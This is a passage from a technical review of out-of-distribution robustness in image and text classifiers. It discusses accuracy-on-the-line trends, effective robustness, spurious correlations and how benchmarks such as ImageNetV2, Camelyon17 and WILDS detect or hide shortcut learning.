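If τ, M, λ and σ all equal 1 and C is m/2, then Γ is m/8. A classifier that uses eight nuisance features gets at least 63% of such cases wrong after the shift, and one that uses 40 gets at least 99% wrong. Each of the 40 could look unimportant alone, so a tester who checked them one at a time might miss the problem, but a broad change that moved them all in the wrong direction would reveal it. This is probably the best mathematical case for generic benchmarks, although it depends on the shift working consistently against the classifier's weights.

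### A test with two kinds of noise

The Gaussian model also predicts when the line should break for reasons unrelated to the direction of a shift. Let Σ and Σ′ be the ID and OOD covariance matrices of the inputs, which record how much the inputs vary in each direction. On the probit scale, a linear classifier θ has an ID accuracy of θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ) and an OOD accuracy of θ·μ/√(θᵀΣ′θ). The ratio of the two is the same for all classifiers only if Σ′ is a multiple of Σ. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every input coordinate violates this condition unless Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

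Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained many models on ordinary pictures and tested them on two noisy versions. One had independent noise in every pixel. The other had noise of similar size and the same covariance as the pictures, so pixels that tend to vary together in the pictures also varied together in the noise. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for, was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

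The result supports the covariance explanation, at least for this kind of change. It also makes a broken line weaker evidence of a shortcut. For example, an X-ray might show two legitimate signs of a disease. One is faint but very consistent, with a mean of 0.1 and noise of 0.05, and a classifier that uses it is 97.7% accurate. The other is bold but variable, with a mean of 1 and noise of 1, and a classifier that uses it is 84.1% accurate. Adding noise of 0.5 to both signs lowers the accuracies to 57.9% and 81.4%. The ranking reverses because the added noise hides the faint sign, although neither classifier had learned a misleading association.

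A straight line also does not require normally distributed data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line by the overlap between models' correct answers. They compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of pictures, and in 76% of pairs this happened on fewer than 5%. Mania and Sra prove that if better models get right everything that weaker ones do, accuracies must lie near a line unless the data shift a lot. The size of the shift here means how much it changes how often particular combinations of models succeed and fail.

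Both conditions are necessary. In one of their examples, three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% have perfectly nested correct answers, but a large shift gives them 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. In another, the shift is about as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make independent errors, and the middle one is 16 points off. Their explanation applies to agreement whatever its cause, so models that all learned the same shortcut could also produce a line, because they would tend to succeed on the same pictures.

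### Well-specified splits

A *well-specified split* is a pair of training and test distributions on which the best predictor that uses spurious features does worse OOD than the best one that does not. "Best" has to mean best on the training distribution, because a predictor fitted to the OOD data could use s in whatever way helped there, including in reverse at r = −1, and would never do worse than a predictor without s.

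*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes one such condition in words. Under this condition, non-causal correlations must reverse out of distribution, or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to their noise.

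In the two-feature example, where the best predictor on the training data gives c and s equal weight, the split is well-specified exactly when r is below 0.414. A reversal always meets this condition, but a weakening does so only if it is strong enough. If the core feature also weakens by a factor a, the threshold drops to 0.414a, so a benchmark that makes the whole task harder must weaken the spurious feature even more to qualify.

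Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier could learn to look for the tube. This correlation might hold at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment. But untreated patients have no tube, so a classifier that took its absence as a sign of health would miss the people who need a diagnosis.

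Checking the definition directly requires a predictor that uses only core features, but nobody knows which features those are when the cue is unanticipated. A link between well-specified splits and accuracy on the line would therefore be useful, because anyone can plot the accuracies of many models without knowing which features the models use. Salaudeen and colleagues assert such a link, in which the line disappears when their conditions hold. They audited existing benchmarks and concluded that most are misspecified.

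### What a perfect line rules out

One exact form of this claim is that well-specified splits with a perfect line have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possibilities. Similarly, a line drawn on a sheet of paper takes up no area, so a point chosen at random from the sheet has probability zero of landing on it, even though the line exists.

The two-feature example shows how such a result arises. Each possible split is a point (a, r), where a > 0 is the factor applied to the core feature and r is the factor applied to the spurious one. A linear classifier with weights u on c and w on s has probit-scale accuracies of (u + w)/√(u² + w²) ID and (au + rw)/√(u² + w²) OOD. Across all choices of u and w, these accuracies lie on one straight line only if r = a, meaning that the change weakens both features by the same proportion. The splits with a perfect line therefore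 form a diagonal, which has no area. Well-specified splits have r below 0.414a, so none lies on that diagonal.

But the measure-zero part of this result is weak, because splits with a perfect line have measure zero whether they are well-specified or misspecified. Measure zero alone does not rule out well-specified splits that come arbitrarily close to a perfect line. In the two-feature example, the gap between the diagonal and the threshold rules them out, and that gap depends on which classifiers one includes.

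Benchmark designers also pick particular hospitals, cameras and years, or blur every picture with the same algorithm, rather than drawing splits at random from a space of possibilities. Such choices could fall near a special set far more often than uniform draws would. For instance, blur might weaken many features by similar proportions, which would place it close to the diagonal. Because the set has measure zero, a small random disturbance would almost surely move a split off it, but the distance could be very small. Every real trend is imperfect anyway, and even the tightest in the survey by Miller and colleagues has an R² of 0.997.

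### Strong lines on well-specified splits

The set of models matters at least as much as the split. Suppose that r = 0, so the split is well-specified, and that a survey contains only equal-weight classifiers of varying quality. We represent quality by adding random noise to each classifier's sum c + s, with a standard deviation n that varies between classifiers. A classifier's accuracy is then Φ(2/√(2 + n²)) ID and Φ(1/√(2 + n²)) OOD. On the probit scale, the OOD value is always half the ID value, so the classifiers lie exactly on a line. They all rely on the shortcut to the same degree, and improving them only moves them up the line.

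Adding a few core-only classifiers can leave ID and OOD accuracy strongly correlated. One example has 99 such equal-weight classifiers, with ID accuracies evenly spaced on the probit scale from 69% to 92%, and one noise-free core-only classifier. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale is still 0.94. The core-only classifier's OOD accuracy is 15 points higher than the line through the others predicts, but a reader could not tell from the correlation alone that this classifier exists.

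This is consistent with theorems about lines that must hold for every model. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the property as all models lying within a distance ε of the line on the probit scale. They note that a small ε forces the correlation to be close to 1 or −1. A correlation close to 1 or −1 doesn't guarantee a small ε, since it summarises the whole group and one distant model has little effect on it. Miller and his co-authors define the property for an explicit family of models, and their main conjecture covers only models trained in the standard way on the training distribution. If standard training leads these models to rely similarly on the same shortcut, they can fall on a line that hides it.

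Whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with ID accuracy can depend on which models are tested. For a classifier with weight w on the spurious feature, ID accuracy rises as w goes from 0 to 1, but OOD accuracy rises only until w reaches r and then falls. At r = 0.5, OOD accuracy goes from 84.1% at w = 0 to 86.8% at w = 0.5, then back to 85.6% at w = 1. A set of models with w below 0.5 would therefore show a rising trend on this split, while a set with w above 0.5 would show *accuracy on the inverse line*, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues expect rising trends for small shifts and inverse ones for larger shifts, because more features become misleading as the data change more, but they call this ordering informal.

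Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues also suggest that OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy even when a spurious correlation shifts. They used a version of the FMoW satellite images in which region and label are correlated in training, and tested more than 400 models on the original WILDS test set. With correct training labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. The trend turned negative when they corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained the models until they had memorised the errors. They did not compare the best predictor with one that ignored region, so the split may not be well-specified. Still, a developer could not have concluded from the rising trend that the models ignored region.

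Salaudeen claims more than the mathematics supports when he says in the Stanford HAI article that benchmarks with accuracy on the line do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore. If the line means a trend among the models that someone happened to test, the survey of equal-weight classifiers at r = 0 is a counterexample. On real data, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 on a full set of wildlife pictures and −0.77 on a selected part of it.

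## Surveys of many models: accuracy on the line and effective robustness

To find out how often real models fall on a line, researchers have run hundreds of models on the same pairs of datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included synthetic shifts, such as noise and blur, which alter existing pictures, and natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of unmodified photographs. The models included 78 standard ones, as well as models trained by methods meant to make them robust and models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

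### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and his co-authors begin with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. They would call the first model more robust, because much of the second model's OOD score comes from its higher accuracy in general.

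They therefore compare each model with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. They fit a line to the standard models and write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at an ID accuracy of x. The *effective robustness* of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

They fit the line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)) and straightens the trend much as the probit scale does.

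A calculation with an invented line shows how this works. Suppose that the standard models follow

probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(ID accuracy) − 0.3

and that a new model scores 80% ID and 70% OOD. The probit of 80% is 0.842, so the line gives 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.3 = 0.457, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 67.6%. The model's effective robustness is 70 − 67.6 = +2.4 percentage points. A model on the same line with an ID accuracy of 90% would score 80.3% OOD. It would lose 9.7 points where the line predicts a loss of 12.4 for a model at 80%, so comparing raw losses would favour the more accurate model even though both are typical.

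A difference of 2.4 points may also be due to chance. One of the natural test sets in the survey has only 1,109 pictures, so at an accuracy near 68%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points either way.

A method can raise effective robustness while making the model worse, so Taori and colleagues add *relative robustness*, which is the OOD accuracy of a model trained with the method minus that of the same model trained without it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it, shows why both measures are necessary. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5.

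An even simpler way to get above the line, as Miller and colleagues point out, is to sometimes answer at random. If the typical model from the invented example replaced half its answers with random guesses among ten classes, its accuracy would be 45% ID and 38.8% OOD. The line predicts 34.0% OOD at that ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be +4.8 points. In the half of its answers that it did not guess, it would rely on any shortcut exactly as before.

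### What the ImageNet models did

ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy very well on most of the natural datasets. The r² was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Most methods meant to improve robustness left models close to the linear trend.

The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, but the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. One model trained with Google's collection of 300 million images reached 1.1 points, meaning its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection scored −0.23.

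Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. Several models did much better than expected on corruptions but no better than expected on ImageNetV2. Some corruptions, such as blur, were more predictive than others, but training on blurred images did not produce substantial effective robustness on the natural datasets. This is another reason to treat a good score on ImageNet-C as weak evidence about other changes.

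Models differed much more on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and other renditions. Effective robustness reached 29.1 points for models with extra training data and 11.2 for a model trained on heavily distorted pictures. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for ImageNetV2, because accuracy falls much further on ImageNet-R, which leaves more room for improvement. Still, they suggest that a benchmark can separate models better when its designers start from a more specific guess, in this case about texture.

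ImageNet-A, a more extreme case, contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The line relating the two accuracies therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50.

The reviews NeurIPS published alongside the survey raise two relevant objections. All the models were ImageNet classifiers, and one reviewer was not convinced that a straight line on the logit scale was the best way to control for accuracy. Another reviewer, who strongly supported the paper, replied that a poor fit might be a good way to identify an interesting new benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues later developed a similar idea into a formal argument.

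### Lines beyond ImageNet

Miller and colleagues answered the first objection by surveying more than 3,000 models, including some for satellite and wildlife images. The table gives R² on the probit scale. CIFAR-10.2 is a new test set whose creators tried to replicate how CIFAR-10 was built.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
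| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam alone | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by comparing it with stored examples, followed the same line as neural networks. The iWildCam results are much less regular. Their R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, although the survey lists iWildCam among the precise trends.

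Pretraining a model means training it on one dataset before fine-tuning it on the task's own data. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for iWildCam but not for FMoW. Miller and his co-authors conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which may help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite pictures, which all look straight down. Their conjecture illustrates how a departure from the line could point to a cue.

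Later work has confirmed the trend and its limits. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual changes to pictures, reports that larger models had higher OOD accuracy. But in one model family, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 once ID accuracy was held fixed, so size brought no benefit beyond its effect on ID accuracy. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared ID accuracy with several other measures of model behaviour and found that none was consistently the best predictor of OOD accuracy. Some datasets, such as Camelyon17, are clear exceptions to the trend, and Teney and colleagues describe flat, patternless and falling plots as well as rising ones.

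Where the line holds, Miller and colleagues note that choosing the best model for the shifted data amounts to choosing the best one on the ordinary ID test. This is convenient for a developer who wants high accuracy, but a generic benchmark that ranks models almost the same way as the ID test probably won't help much in identifying the ones with shortcuts.

### Models with different training data

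Effective robustness depends on which data count as in-distribution (ID), which is a problem when models learn from different datasets. CLIP models, for example, learn from captioned images and can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet (zero-shot classification). Early results suggested that they were far more robust than standard ImageNet classifiers.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test can reverse this conclusion. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models did when the ID test was drawn from YFCC. Each group had lower ID accuracy on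 the test that matched the other group's training data, so the line predicted lower OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looked better by comparison.

They proposed controlling for both ID accuracies at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests, the predicted OOD accuracy is now given by

logit(β(x, y)) = v·logit(x) + w·logit(y) + b

where v, w and b are numbers fitted to the models' results. The prediction is a plane instead of a line. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned pictures, average effective robustness over four OOD tests fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. On ImageNet-R, the fit across models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two improved from an R² of 0.216 to 0.982.

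These results suggest that the apparent advantage of CLIP models came from comparing them on other models' home ground. They do not suggest that CLIP models use the same cues as ImageNet classifiers. In the two-feature example from the previous section, let one ID test be the original data (r = 1) and the other come from data in which s has no relation to the label (r = 0). Write z₁ and z₀ for a linear classifier's accuracies on these tests on the probit scale. Its OOD accuracy on that scale is then exactly

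r·z₁ + (1 − r)·z₀

This holds for every linear classifier, however much it uses s. At r = −1, the core-only classifier scores 84.1% OOD and the equal-weight one scores 50.0%, yet both lie on the plane and have an effective robustness of zero, because the second ID test already accounts for their different reliance on s.

The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out large models with private training data. For such models, it may not be clear whether a benchmark is still OOD.

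### Whether gains on one shift carry over to others

A generic benchmark could still be useful for unknown shortcuts if improvements on it tended to come with improvements under other shifts. A developer could then work on the shifts that are easy to test and expect some protection from the rest. For *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained or tested more than 100,000 models, covering 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test data from eight datasets. They found that methods that improved accuracy under one kind of shift tended to improve it under others, even when they were designed for only one.

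For most of the pairs, Jeon and her co-authors controlled the shift themselves. In one dataset of simple shapes, a spurious correlation might make the training pictures mostly red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, with 1% counterexamples, while every combination of shape and colour was equally common in the test pictures. Other shifts made some colours rare in training or left them out. The spurious correlation was the hardest of these shifts for the models, and adding another shift to it barely lowered accuracy further.

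But the study measures gains relative to a basic ResNet-18 and does not adjust them for ID accuracy. The most successful methods, which randomly alter the training pictures, also raised accuracy when there was no shift. Some of the carry-over may therefore occur because the models are better overall, as the line would predict.

The gains also depended on whether the models were pretrained. Among models trained from scratch, the four picture-altering methods raised average accuracy on the controlled datasets from the basic model's 62.4% to between 69.0% and 71.5%. On the real-world datasets (iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17), they lowered the average from 53.9% to between 48.8% and 52.2%. With pretraining, all four methods beat the basic model on the real-world datasets by about 5 to 9 points.

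Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined how language models' scores on different OOD tests correlate after the effect of ID accuracy is removed. The models had to judge how two sentences were logically related, for instance whether one followed from the other. At many points during fine-tuning, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy on the ID test and on seven OOD tests. They predicted each OOD score from the ID score, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated these differences across tests. The differences are a form of effective robustness, measured over the course of training instead of across many finished models.

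They found no consistent pattern. Two OOD tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one OOD test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Several models were close to chance on some tests, so part of the inconsistency may be noise, and the study covers a single task. Even so, it is a more direct check of whether robustness carries over than the one by Jeon and her co-authors, and the results are a reason not to treat one good OOD score as protection against shortcuts in general.

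### Three explanations for a line

A line shows that models of equal ID accuracy also have nearly equal OOD accuracy. It does not show whether they use shortcuts, because at least three situations could produce it:

- **Shared cues.** All the models rely on the same spurious feature to a similar degree, so the shift affects them all alike.
- **An intact correlation.** The models may differ in how much they use the feature, but it still predicts the label in the new data.
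- **Cancelling effects.** The shift helps a model on some pictures and hurts it on others, or hurts different models on different pictures, and the averages come out similar.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on shared cues. As the previous section described, Mania and Sra found that ImageNet models tend to be right about the same pictures. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained models rose above the line partway through fine-tuning and made markedly different predictions from standard models at that stage. They correctly classified 10% of the examples that no other model in the comparison got right. As fine-tuning continued, their ID and OOD accuracies both kept rising, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 disappeared. Training on ImageNet thus seems to have made them behave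 more like the other models.

However, two models can agree about which pictures are easy without using identical cues. Both could recognise a clear photograph of a zebra, one by its stripes and the other by its outline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of 326 image classifiers, also suggests that cues vary. Among convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, more accurate models relied more on shape relative to texture. Among transformers, a newer design, this relation was weak, so a transformer's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it uses shape. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks also fall on the same line despite processing pictures in very different ways, which is another reason to doubt that models on the line use identical cues.

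It is especially plausible that spurious correlations survive in datasets that repeat an earlier procedure, as ImageNetV2 does. Most of the spurious features in ImageNet probably still predict the label in ImageNetV2, which may help to explain why models' accuracies on the two datasets fall so close to a line. ObjectNet deliberately breaks the link between objects and their usual rooms and poses, and accuracies on it fit a line slightly less closely. In experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, a fully fine-tuned model had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. These comparisons are only suggestive, because r² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread.

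Štefánik and colleagues offer more direct evidence from question answering. They tested whether their OOD datasets contained the same shortcuts as the original training data by training new models on each dataset and measuring how much accuracy fell when a shortcut no longer worked. A model trained on the search-engine questions depended on the shortcuts about as much as one trained on the original data, while models trained on two other OOD datasets depended on them about five times as much.

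Cancelling effects are easy to overlook because a benchmark score is an average. For example, half the pictures in a benchmark might have unusual backgrounds and the other half unusual textures. A model that relies on background might lose 20 points on the first half and none on the second, while a model that relies on texture does the reverse. Both lose 10 points overall, so if they had the same ID accuracy, they would appear at the same point in the plot.

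Gains and losses can also cancel out within one model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that the loss of accuracy between two versions of the same pictures equals the share of pictures the model newly gets wrong minus the share it newly gets right. A model that falls from 80% to 68% may have got 12 pictures in 100 newly wrong, or 22 newly wrong and 10 newly right. The change affects many more answers in the second case, but the two averages are the same in both. Counting newly wrong and newly right answers separately requires both versions of each picture, so it is possible with ImageNet-C but not with ObjectNet or WILDS, whose test pictures have no unaltered counterparts.

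The three situations can also occur together, and a plot of ID against OOD accuracy does not distinguish them. It does justify concluding that the benchmark gives little reason to prefer one model on the line to another with the same ID accuracy, though one of them may still rely much more on a shortcut.

### The loss that all models share

Effective robustness measures a model's distance from the line, so it excludes the accuracy loss that the line predicts. In the invented example, a typical model's accuracy falls from 80% to 67.6%, yet its effective robustness is zero. A shortcut that every model in the survey has learned could cause this 12.4-point loss.

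For example, at r = 0, the accuracy of the best equal-weight classifier from the previous section falls from 92.1% to 76.0% entirely because of the shortcut, yet its effective robustness is zero. The raw drop in accuracy would at least show that something had gone wrong.

The raw loss of accuracy is also ambiguous because the new pictures may be harder, as with WILDS. Taori and his co-authors chose natural datasets whose labels people had checked, and they cite research in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 pictures are therefore not much harder for people, although they could still be harder for models.

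Miller and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the images. They tested ImageNet-trained models zero-shot on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. These models had trained on neither dataset, so they should not have learned patterns peculiar to CIFAR-10. Their accuracies fell on a different line from those of models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on the two tests but still below it. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if models learn features that are more useful there than elsewhere. Miller and colleagues attribute the rest to harder images in CIFAR-10.2, but a shortcut learned from ImageNet could also contribute if it happened to work better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-10.2.

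## Re-analysis: splits and subsets where the trend breaks

The surveys found a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy on most pairs of datasets, but not all. The exceptions matter because models with equal ID accuracy score very differently on them, which gives a developer information that the ID test does not. The clearest exception is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset that WILDS splits by hospital. When Miller and colleagues trained a wide range of models on it, those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on data from the new hospital. A straight line explained only 40% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² = 0.40).

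### Why Camelyon17 has no line

A model that falls from 95% to 50% has very probably learned something that holds only at the training hospitals. But a wide spread among models could also have other causes, and Miller and colleagues tested several. Random variation between training runs does not explain it, because R² stayed at 0.39 when they trained each model design ten times and averaged the results. Pretraining on ImageNet did not restore the linear trend either, with an R² of only 0.05.

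The small number of independent test cases is a more plausible explanation. The test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble one another. To imitate this, Miller and his co-authors filled test sets with altered copies of a limited number of CIFAR pictures of airplanes and cats. R² was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with a hundred or more per class. Repetition in the training set had much less effect.

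The ID test may also be part of the cause. Its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so a model can do well partly by learning the peculiarities of those slides. An early version of iWildCam, the wildlife photo dataset, had a similar problem. Its ID test included frames from the same bursts of photographs as the training set, and pretrained models had similar ID scores but very different OOD scores, forming a nearly vertical line. The trend was much clearer in a later version that separated the training and ID test sets by date.

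In the most informative experiment, Miller and colleagues changed only the training data, randomly altering the colours of the patches to mimic the visual differences between hospitals. OOD accuracy rose considerably, and R² rose to 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages of ten. The test slides were the same as before, so their small number can't explain all of the original spread. Colour is therefore a likely cue. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise lists traces of staining and of how hospitals collect samples as possible spurious features in this dataset.

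Camelyon17 exposed large differences that the ID test had missed, as one would hope from a generic benchmark, but it did not identify the cue. The researchers tried altering colours because earlier work on a similar task had found that this helped.

### How the choice of models can hide a falling trend

Teney and colleagues found that Camelyon17 also contains falling trends, in which models with higher ID accuracy do worse at the new hospital. They started from ten networks that the WILDS designers had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten further seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, classifiers trained for more epochs had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

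These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and his co-authors also trained sets of 24 classifiers that had to differ from one another. Write h for the features that the frozen network computes from a training picture, and gᵢ for the i-th classifier's score for its preferred answer. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) records how strongly that score responds to each feature. Training then minimised

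classification loss + λ × sum of ∇gᵢ(h)·∇gⱼ(h) over all pairs of classifiers and all training pictures

If two classifiers respond to the same features, their gradients point in similar directions and the second term is large, so this method pushes them towards different features. The resulting classifiers showed the falling trend clearly. In some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the two-feature example when the weight on the spurious feature passes its best OOD value.

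When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical line with no sign of a trade-off. The networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that pooling them hides the trend within each one. Surveys usually compare fully trained models with many different architectures, so they could miss similar trends on other datasets.

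The evidence is limited because Teney and colleagues judged the trends by eye, sometimes from enlarged plots, and because the diversity method produced some classifiers too inaccurate for most developers to consider deploying. But they also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, using only well-known training methods. One of the four is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the kind of bird in training, but the OOD score is accuracy on the model's worst combination of bird and background, so an inverse trend is unsurprising.

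Another, WildTime-arXiv, is closer to a generic benchmark. The model assigns abstracts of scientific preprints to one of 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts come from a different period than the training abstracts. Nobody had built in a misleading cue, yet higher ID accuracy came with lower OOD accuracy. This may partly be because the popularity of subjects changes over time. Learning which categories are common in the training period improves a model's accuracy in that period but reduces it in others, whatever words the model uses to recognise a subject.

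Teney et al. call the underlying problem *misspecification*, meaning that the training objective rewards something that harms OOD accuracy. Salaudeen et al. use the same word for a benchmark that fails to penalise shortcuts. A split that shows misspecification in Teney et al.'s sense is often well-specified in Salaudeen et al.'s.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Sanyal and colleagues show that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can produce a falling trend even without a misleading correlation like the one in Waterbirds. To memorise a wrongly labelled picture, a model has to use some feature that distinguishes it from correctly labelled ones. A shift that moves many of these nuisance features against the model's weights can then cause the accumulated errors that the paper's theorem describes.

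Shortcuts can make this worse. According to Sanyal and colleagues, a shortcut tends to overshadow the more complex legitimate signal, which enlarges the set of nuisance features. They also report that larger datasets don't solve the problem and may worsen it. One plausible reason is that a larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more errors to memorise.

Real datasets do have such errors. The labels in iWildCam apply to whole sequences of frames, so an animal's name is attached to many empty frames from just before or after it appeared. When Miller and colleagues removed doubtful frames from the test set, R² rose by only one or two percentage points. This does not test Sanyal and colleagues' explanation, because the models had still trained on the wrong labels.

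An inverse trend is therefore evidence that models rely on something unstable, but they may depend slightly on each of hundreds of cues rather than on one that a tester could find and remove.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Salaudeen and colleagues used the theorems on well-specified splits to audit benchmarks, checking each dataset for accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They found it in most of the leading datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a suite of image datasets that differ in style, source or location. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified for testing reliance on spurious correlations. This would also explain why ordinary training often gives the highest OOD accuracy on them, since removing shortcuts doesn't help when the shortcuts still work.

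They did find a few well-specified datasets, and they advise designers to look for *natural interventions*, such as a pandemic. Chest X-rays from the Covid-19 pandemic illustrate why this might work. Suppose a hospital used a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients, then began using it for everyone with a cough. A classifier that took signs of the portable machine as evidence of disease would lose accuracy, because the pandemic changed hospital practice far more than an ordinary move between hospitals would.

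Scoring models on their worst group can also reveal failures that average accuracy hides, but only if the groups separate cases where a cue helps from cases where it misleads. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background, so one group contains only waterbirds on land. In FMoW, the groups are regions of the world, and accuracy in the worst region still followed a tight linear trend, perhaps because each region contains both buildings for which a given cue works and buildings for which it fails.

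*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, whose spurious signals are simple and shift strongly, with DomainBed-style datasets, whose shifts are subtle and involve many features. The datasets with strong shifts were mostly designed around a particular cue, which makes them less useful for testing unanticipated shortcuts. A pandemic is more useful for this purpose because it disturbs cues that no designer chose.

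Stanford HAI relays the audit's recommendation that researchers prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Using this as the only criterion would be risky, because the linear trend also breaks when the test set contains few independent cases, when ID test images nearly duplicate training images, or when noise hides a faint but legitimate sign. Camelyon17 would meet the criterion, partly for reasons like these.

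### Searching for a subset that breaks the trend

The audit treats each benchmark as a whole. But a benchmark with a strong line could still contain many examples on which better models do worse, since gains on the other examples can outweigh the losses. To look for them, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect. It needs no labels for backgrounds, patients or other suspected causes, and works as follows:

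1. Train many different models on the same ID data. The number ranged from 710 models for CivilComments to 4,200 for a collection of photographs called VLCS, and the designs from AlexNet to recent transformers.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record which OOD examples it gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise the quantity below.
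4. Measure the correlation on the resulting subset with models that played no part in the search.

The quantity to minimise is

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The first term is the correlation across models, with accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. For the search, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models. They used another 20% to choose the search's settings and the remaining 20% for the final measurement. They repeated the search for many values of S and recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

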